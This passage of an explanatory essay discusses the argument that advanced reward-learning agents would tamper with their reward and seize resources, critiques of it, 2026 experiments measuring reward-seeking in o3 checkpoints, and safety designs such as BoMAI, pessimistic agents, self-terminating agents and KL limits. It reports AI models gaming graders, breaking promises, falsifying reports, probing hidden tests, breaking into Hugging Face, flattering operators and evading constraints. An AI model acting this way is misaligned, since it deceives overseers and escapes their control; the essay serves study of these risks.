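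Cohen answered that the agent's deeper motives don't matter. If Edward Snowden tried to enter the White House, we could predict his arrest without knowing why he wanted to go in. Similarly, if an agent is trying to maximise its reward, we can work out what follows without knowing why. This covers the player who chases points only out of competitiveness, but not the monk, who isn't trying to maximise reward. He doesn't treat the drug's pleasure as evidence about what he ought to want, so in Cohen's sense it isn't reward for him. Cohen's definition protects the argument but leaves open which trained systems it applies to.

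The monk's example is also less reassuring than it seems. Quintin Pope, who worked with Turner, said that an AI would probably want control of the reward button anyway, to stop people from using it to change its values. It would then be seeking power to serve goals it already had. So even if Turner's objection defeats Cohen's explanation of why an agent would interfere with its reward, it doesn't show that the agent would leave the button alone.

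### What people show

Critics objected that human brains learn partly by reinforcement, yet most people don't arrange their lives around hits of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward. Cohen replied that this wrongly assumes people are pure reinforcement learners. For example, people feel attracted to others before any romantic contact could have rewarded the feeling. If evolution built some of our goals directly into the brain, we don't have to infer those goals from a signal, so there is no signal to tamper with.

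A commenter pointed out that Cohen had described his opponents unfairly, since they had allowed for other kinds of learning and for reward circuits that are present from birth. The correction is fair, but Cohen's example concerns inborn goals, which are different from inborn reward circuits. If he is right about inborn goals, then people are a poor guide to what a pure reward learner would do. That removes a reason to be confident that such a learner wouldn't seek reward, but it isn't evidence that it would.

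A related argument starts from evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever spread our genes, but people use contraception and few of us care about genetic fitness as such, so a process that selects for something needn't produce a creature that wants it. This supports Turner's general point but doesn't refute Cohen's argument. Natural selection never showed anyone a running fitness score, so nobody could learn what changed the score and then find a way to fake it. Cohen's agent receives such a number at every step and has to use it to learn what its task is.

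### Do the six assumptions reach catastrophe?

A commenter also doubted the end of the argument. They could see why an advanced agent might interfere with its reward, but not how catastrophe followed without further assumptions.

The last two assumptions provide part of the answer, but they don't show that the agent would want all the energy people need. That conclusion also depends on each extra defence being worth its risks, so the commenter was right that the six assumptions don't imply it.

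Cohen himself found another gap. The argument also requires that a test between the distal and proximal models be possible. He counts an impossible test as an infinitely expensive one, which puts the problem under Assumption 4, and admits that he is letting himself off "on a technicality". The gap can be used, because an agent that knows it will never see another reward cannot find out which model is correct, so the best it can do is pursue reward under both. It would put the paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera and guard it, and it would also spend vast resources on raising the number on the magic box.

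### What trained models do

In 2022 these arguments were purely theoretical. Cohen noted that developers often kept RL-trained language models close to a model that imitates human text, and he thought this might make them safe by violating Assumption 2. He expected developers to relax this constraint as RL improved. Developers have since greatly expanded RL training, and researchers have begun to measure whether models pursue high scores.

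In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI faced the same ambiguity as the agent with the magic box. If the grader, the automated process that scores a model's work, rewards what the developers want, a model that serves the developers behaves identically to one that serves the grader. The researchers needed a way to tell the two models apart, as the sheet of paper does for the box and the camera.

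They used false beliefs. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents in which the grader prefers one style of code and users, say, prefer the opposite. A second copy read documents with the preferences swapped. If $R$ is the rate at which a copy uses style $f$, the measure is

$$R(\text{grader wants } f,\ \text{users want not-}f)\;-\;R(\text{grader wants not-}f,\ \text{users want } f)$$

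A positive result means the model follows the grader's preference over the other party's. The documents described only what each party preferred, not how AI models behave, so a model couldn't score highly by imitating models it had read about. The team tried three harmless features, such as single or double quotation marks, and set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law.

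They applied this to four checkpoints, or saved stages, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the preference for the grader over each of the three other parties grew from early to late training. Preferences among those three changed comparatively little, which suggests that the models weren't just becoming more responsive to authority. The growth was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

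Then they raised the stakes. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and can finish its task only by breaking the promise. The documents gave the grader and OpenAI's leadership opposite views on whether honesty or finishing matters more. The figures are the rates at which the model broke its promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | Difference |
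|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The test resembled the situations in the documents, so the exact numbers may not carry over to unrelated tasks. A second test, where the model could falsify a regulatory report, gave the same pattern. The 87% is also close to how often the late checkpoint broke the promise before reading any of the documents. The change in its behaviour came from telling it that the grader valued honesty.

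To test the method, the team trained models to please a known party and checked whether the measure identified that party. It usually did, but a model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. The team's shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), also reports results for models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat for reward. In one, the average shift towards the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original model. In a weaker example of such cheating, based on another model, the shift rose much less, from 2 points to 15.

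### Why it would spread, and whether it always does

These results don't refute Turner's account of training. If training strengthens whatever thinking came before a reward, it will strengthen thinking about the grader whenever that thinking helps. The Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology, makes this exact. When selection is the only thing at work, the average level of a trait $T$ changes by

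$$\Delta \bar T = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,T)}{\bar w}$$

where $w$ is how strongly training favours each attempt, $\bar w$ is its average, and the covariance is positive if attempts with the trait do better. Suppose, for illustration, that a model thinks about its grader in 10% of its attempts, and that these succeed 60% of the time while the rest succeed 40% of the time. If training favours attempts in proportion to their success, the share rises to about 14% after one round and to more than 85% after ten.

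*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows the effect in a small simulation. The reward depended only on the quality of an action, but a trait that correlated positively with quality became more common, and one that correlated negatively became rarer.

Teun van der Weij and colleagues generalised this kind of accounting in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. A simpler mathematical model in *Physics of RL* also shows that enough variety in training can make thinking about reward dominant, even if it is very rare at the start. This supports Cohen's guess that a strategy learned in unfamiliar games would carry over to other settings,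 though the outcome would depend on the training.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the o3 experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RL, and did not find the same effect. One negative result on a different model doesn't overturn the o3 finding, but it counts against the idea that RL automatically produces reward-seeking.

### Which assumptions the evidence supports

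Assumption 1 has held up best. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two of the o3 checkpoints reasoned openly about graders in about 30% of transcripts. One, asked for a random odd number, noticed a stray note about a grader that rewarded even numbers and answered 4. Models can evidently form hypotheses about where their scores come from. The same behaviour is less direct evidence against the kind of overwhelming bias that Assumption 3 rules out. But pleasing a grader falls short of taking control of the signal the grader sends, and in the main experiment the researchers had instilled the models' beliefs themselves.

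There is also some evidence for Assumption 2, that agents will go out of their way to learn how reward works. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in which the model hid code in its early submissions to reveal what the secret tests contained. In August 2026 the evaluation organisation METR found that OpenAI agents that had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face seemed mainly to be trying to learn how their test was scored. Meinke (2026), who co-wrote the o3 study, argues in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* that training had surely never rewarded that break-in itself, so the agents must have been led to it by pursuing a high score. The inference is reasonable, but nobody has run the controlled comparison that would confirm it.

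Assumption 4 is only partly tested. Looking for a grading script takes little effort, but Cohen's agent also keeps learning from its rewards over a very long future. A language model usually doesn't see its training reward at all, and its tasks end after hours or days. A model could also please its grader only to protect some other goal, and the o3 experiment can't distinguish this from seeking approval for its own sake. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the misalignment of current systems as increasingly centred on scoring well but "still somewhat incoherent", so they are less consistent than an agent that protects one number for a million years. These experiments didn't test assumptions 5 and 6, which concern taking power and winning a contest with people.

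## What safety measures do Hutter's textbook and later work offer?

Hutter, Quarel and Catt (2024) wrote *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter's second book on universal AI, for students. They call the book, published in May 2024, both a prequel and a sequel to his 2005 book on the theory. It teaches the mathematics that readers of the earlier book were expected to know, and it adds twenty years of progress, including programs that approximate AIXI. The last part, Part VI, "Safety and Discussion", has chapters called "AGI Safety" and "Philosophy of AI". The closing discussion covers whether anyone can build superintelligent agents, whether somebody inevitably will, and what might follow.

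The publisher's page for the book by Hutter and colleagues carries endorsements, some from people close to him. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind who wrote his doctorate under Hutter, recommends it to anyone who wants to study superintelligence mathematically. Jürgen Schmidhuber calls it important and timely, and the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy calls it "seminal work". None of the endorsers assesses the safety chapter in detail.

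Hutter summarised the safety research in a 2024 keynote, *ASI Safety via AIXI*. He described artificial superintelligence (ASI) as being as far beyond people as people are beyond chimpanzees. He said the safety work on AIXI went back perhaps 10 to 15 years. He left aside AI's social and economic risks and argued that researchers can prove things about AIXI's safety because it has an exact definition. He also raised the safety of the agent itself, which might one day be conscious.

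According to one listener, Hutter described a theorem that an unconstrained agent will wirehead. He conjectured that the agent would still protect itself and gather resources afterwards, and offered this to doctoral students as an open problem. The 2022 argument depends on this step to get from tampering to catastrophe. If the listener understood him correctly, Hutter thought it likely but unproved. A proof would have to rule out the possibility that the agent shrinks itself to a tiny loop and needs almost no energy.

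### An agent sealed in with its operator

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) wrote that AIXI would eventually degenerate into "reward hijacking", so people could not rely on it to solve the tasks they set. They proposed an alternative, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), which also learns by weighing world-models but has much less to gain from power.

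BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards. It works in episodes, each of which ends when the operator opens the door, and it tries to maximise only the reward for the current episode. Nothing BoMAI does can affect the outside world until the door opens, and by then it has already received all the reward it is trying to maximise. Taking over the world would therefore not increase that reward, even if BoMAI could work out exactly how to do it.

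BoMAI seeks reward only in the current episode, but it can still learn from everything it observed in earlier ones. When it expects to learn a lot from watching a human mentor, the mentor chooses the actions for a whole episode. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter proved that these episodes become rare and that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. They expect it to do far better than the mentor, but they call this speculation.

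Cohen accepts this sealed room as an exception to Assumption 5, that the agent can take power. He told Hear This Idea that a time limit without a room is less secure. An agent that seeks reward only for the next hour might find a way to stop the clock, which could be much quicker than taking over the world.

BoMAI could still flatter or mislead its operator to get a better score. Cohen thought this "seems bad, but not a disaster", because the agent has no reason to plant instructions for the operator to follow later. Developers could keep adjusting the system until its answers were useful. But everyone else would benefit only from what the operator understood and took out of the room.

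A more serious limit is that the safety proof applies only in the long run. At first, BoMAI might believe a false world-model in which events outside the room affect its score. To deal with this, BoMAI gives less weight to world-models that need a lot of memory, and the proof assumes that modelling the outside world as well as the room takes more memory. A later version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), offers "only informal claims" about the period before BoMAI is almost certainly unambitious. This period matters as much as the one the proof covers, because a catastrophe has to happen only once. BoMAI also needs far too much computation to run, since the world-models it considers must include the true one.

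### An agent that assumes the worst

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a pessimistic agent that doesn't need a sealed room. The agent breaks Assumption 2, on rational planning, because it scores each plan by the worst outcome that any of its plausible world-models predicts, instead of the average.

Suppose, for illustration, that three models are equally plausible, and that the third predicts that someone will switch the agent off if it covers its camera:

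| Plan | Model A | Model B | Model C | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on with the task | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.5 |
| Put paper over the camera | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |

An agent that averages would cover the camera, while the pessimistic agent carries on with the task. Model C only has to be plausible enough to stay in the set, even if it is improbable. The agent has never covered its camera, so nothing in its experience contradicts the model.

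The designer sets the degree of pessimism with a single number, which determines how many models the agent considers. Cohen and Hutter proved that, under an assumption about the agent's models, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will very probably never be the first to cause an event of a kind they want to prevent, even if they don't specify exactly which events those are. The guarantee doesn't cover dangerous actions that the mentor has already taken.

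The agent needs a human mentor because it is so cautious that it would otherwise try almost nothing. When all its options look bad, it asks the mentor to act for it. If the mentor's action turns out well, models that predicted disaster lose plausibility, and the agent can use what it has seen. Over time it asks less often and earns at least as much reward as the mentor. Cohen expects it to outperform people because it can generalise much from watching them, but the more pessimistic it is, the fewer improvements it will risk.

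Cohen pointed to a related practical method, Marc Rigter's RAMBO. It trains a policy to maximise expected reward and a model of the environment to minimise that reward while still fitting past data. Rigter's team tested it on fixed records of past actions. Cohen thought a scaled-up version might plausibly become a safe superhuman learner, but the agents in those tests were nowhere near capable of taking over their own reward.

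### An agent that would rather stop

Hutter's keynote also included the idea of an agent that wants to shut itself down once it becomes powerful enough. The idea comes from how AIXI assigns probabilities. Some of the programs it considers stop producing output, so the probabilities it gives to its possible next observations can add up to less than 1. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpreted the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies, after which it observes nothing and takes no actions. They proved that a reward maximiser treats death exactly like entering a state where the reward is always 0.

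This makes the reward scale important. Ordinarily, subtracting 1 from every reward changes nothing, because every plan of the same length loses the same amount. But death still pays 0. Suppose an agent that expects 0.6 per step has ten steps left:

| Reward scale | Carry on | Die now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 10 × 0.6 = 6 | 0 | Carry on |
| −1 to 0 | 10 × (−0.4) = −4 | 0 | Die now |

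Hutter suggested using the negative scale as a safety measure. While the agent is too weak to shut itself down, the best it can do is perform its task well and keep its losses small, but once it can shut itself down, it prefers to. Designers wouldn't need a separate tripwire, which a clever agent might disable. The measure removes the long future of reward that would give a tampering agent a reason to gather resources, though it breaks none of the six assumptions directly. If every possible reward is below 0, even complete control of the reward signal is worth less than stopping.

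In the forum discussion *Has anyone reviewed Marcus Hutter's ASI Safety via suicide?*, a critic objected that an agent that stops when it becomes powerful does no useful work at that level and doesn't prevent another developer from building one that keeps going. These objections are fair, and the idea could at most protect against building a superintelligence by accident. The critic also asked whether such agents could compete with commercial models. Subtracting a constant from the reward is easy, so the main disadvantage would be losing the agent whenever it became capable enough to stop.

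The most damaging objection is that the agent might seek power in order to die. The theorem is about an action that leads to certain and permanent death. If people can restart the agent, it has a reason to overpower them first. If only people can reach the off switch, the agent has a reason to frighten them into using it.

The theorem also assumes an agent that already knows how its environment works, whereas AIXI has to learn this. Martin and colleagues showed that as AIXI continues to survive, its estimate of the probability of death on the path it actually takes falls towards zero, whatever the true danger. It may still believe that some untried action would kill it, but it is not guaranteed to believe this.

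Hutter has since helped to question the interpretation behind the idea, which treats the missing probability as death. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) argue that it can just as naturally be read as total ignorance about what comes next. Cole Wyeth went further in *AIXI with general utility functions*, a post about the paper, where he wrote that nobody had sufficiently justified the death interpretation.

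An agent can deal with ignorance by assuming the worst. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the worst continuation is 0 forever, so the agent behaves as it would under the death interpretation. If rewards run from −1 to 0, the worst continuation is −1 forever, and the same rule would make the agent avoid stopping, the outcome that was supposed to attract it. The self-terminating agent therefore works only if its designers make stopping count as 0. Wyeth says the paper may support pessimism in the face of ignorance, and that any safety application would come at "a much later stage".

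### Copying people, and where copying fails

Cohen told the Hear This Idea podcast that ideally nobody would use his designs and developers would stick with imitation learning. An imitation learner predicts what a person would do in its situation and does that. No human has taken over the world, so an imitator that did so would have predicted human behavior very badly. Cohen acknowledged that some safety researchers disagree, though he had found none of their arguments convincing. One drawback is that an imitator won't greatly outperform the people it copies.

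Jessica Taylor proposed *quantilization*, a compromise between copying a person and maximising reward. The agent samples from the best fraction $q$ of what a person might do, ranked by reward. No action can become more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was for the person. If $q = 1/10$, an action with a one-in-a-million chance of being chosen by the person has at most a one-in-100,000 chance of being chosen by the agent.

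Cohen thinks that, with an exact model of human behaviour, even a one-in-a-trillion quantilizer would be unlikely to take over the world. But in any new situation, a learned model has to give some probability to actions just because it can't rule them out. If it gives a disastrous action a one-in-a-million chance, the one-in-a-trillion quantilizer can choose that action, and at that point, Cohen said, "you're really just optimizing".

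*Inverse reinforcement learning* removes the reward signal and infers people's goals from their behaviour. The 2022 paper argues that the original ambiguity returns, because the agent learns about human actions from records that reach its machine. One explanation is that people acted to bring about good things in the world, and another is that they acted so that records of human-like actions would reach the machine. An agent that adopted the second explanation would seize the machine to keep the records coming. Cohen thought it somewhat more plausible in this case that an agent would dismiss the second explanation from the start, which would violate Assumption 3.

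Developers use a limit similar to quantilization when they keep an RL-trained language model close to its base model, which predicts human text. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, with Hutter as a co-author, examined whether this would restrain an advanced agent. The usual measure of drift is the KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\beta)=\sum_a \pi(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)}$$

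Here $\pi(a)$ is the probability that the agent takes action $a$, and $\beta(a)$ is the probability that the base model gives it. If the agent always takes an action that the base model gives a probability of 1 in 22,000, the drift is about 10. If the base model gives the action zero probability, the drift is infinite, so the limit forbids the action. The measure would work well if the base model were a perfect copy of a trustworthy person.

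Suppose instead that it is an ideal learner that weighs programs as AIXI does. One program acts as people do. Another acts as people do until some simple event first happens, then maximises reward. Both fit all the data so far. If the second program is 30 bits longer, it has about a billionth of the first's weight. An agent that follows the second program incurs a one-off drift of about 21, however long it then maximises reward. More training data hardly helps, because simple events keep happening for the first time.

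Cohen and colleagues looked for a mild version of this in Mixtral, an open language model. An agent played a teacher talking to a student, whom Mixtral also played. The agent earned more reward when the student's replies sounded positive. The researchers capped the total drift from Mixtral at 10 or 20 per conversation. With a cap of 20, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply earned 0.5 because it counted as neutral. Starting this pattern used up much of the allowed drift, but continuing it used very little.

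Another language model, GPT-3.5, rated the base model's conversations better than the cap-20 agent's about 89% of the time. The researchers also doubted that even one in 22,000 human conversations includes a teacher who repeatedly responds with silence to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the agents behaved less like people than the measure indicated. The experiment showed an agent exploiting behaviour to which the base model assigned a low but nonzero probability. A silent teacher is harmless, however, and the experiment didn't confirm the theoretical claim that reward-maximising strategies are simple.

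They propose making the imitator pessimistic by giving each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person assigns it. If three models assign a strange action probabilities of 0.001, 0.0005 and 0, it gets 0, and no finite drift allowance will permit it. The probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help. If the true model of the person is among the plausible ones, an agent that stays close to this imitator stays at least as close to the person.

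The agent asks for help less often over time, but it may continue to need someone to answer. Cohen and colleagues also don't know how to approximate the imitator with a reasonable amount of computing. They describe the likely result as "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance", which is less than a developer might hope to get from unrestricted RL.

### From AIXI to trained systems

These designs assume that the designer can choose what the agent maximises and how it treats uncertainty. Wyeth's *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* (2026) suggests two ways to approximate this control in a neural network. Developers could try to produce myopia by training only on short-term feedback, and pessimism by using several models to detect unfamiliar situations. Wyeth concedes that RL trains behaviour without giving developers an explicit planner to adjust.

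A reader raised an objection close to Turner's, that the theory takes the agent's goal as given and so can't show which goal a trained system will acquire. This objection also applies to the remedies, because a network trained on short-term reward might still come to care about the distant future. Wyeth replied that a capable system trained on reward across very many tasks should generalise towards something like AIXI, but admitted still being confused about parts of the question. Any guarantee proved for AIXI would "at best" hold for real systems in the limit.

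Hutter has continued to present AIXI mainly as a theory of intelligence. The abstract of his lecture at the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *Focus Period, 'Mathematical Science of AI Safety'* (2025) covers AIXI's definition, optimality and approximations, but doesn't mention safety. The next year he and thirteen co-authors wrote *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI. They use AIXI as the theoretical upper limit of superintelligence. They recommend tracking how far AI automates AI research, and call it "an important problem" to avoid building a superintelligence that can't cooperate. They also return to Hutter's 2012 picture of digital minds in a virtual world, seeking ever more computing power, as one form that a society of superintelligences might take. They write that how thriving humans would fit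 into such societies is an even more important and difficult question, but beyond the scope of their report.
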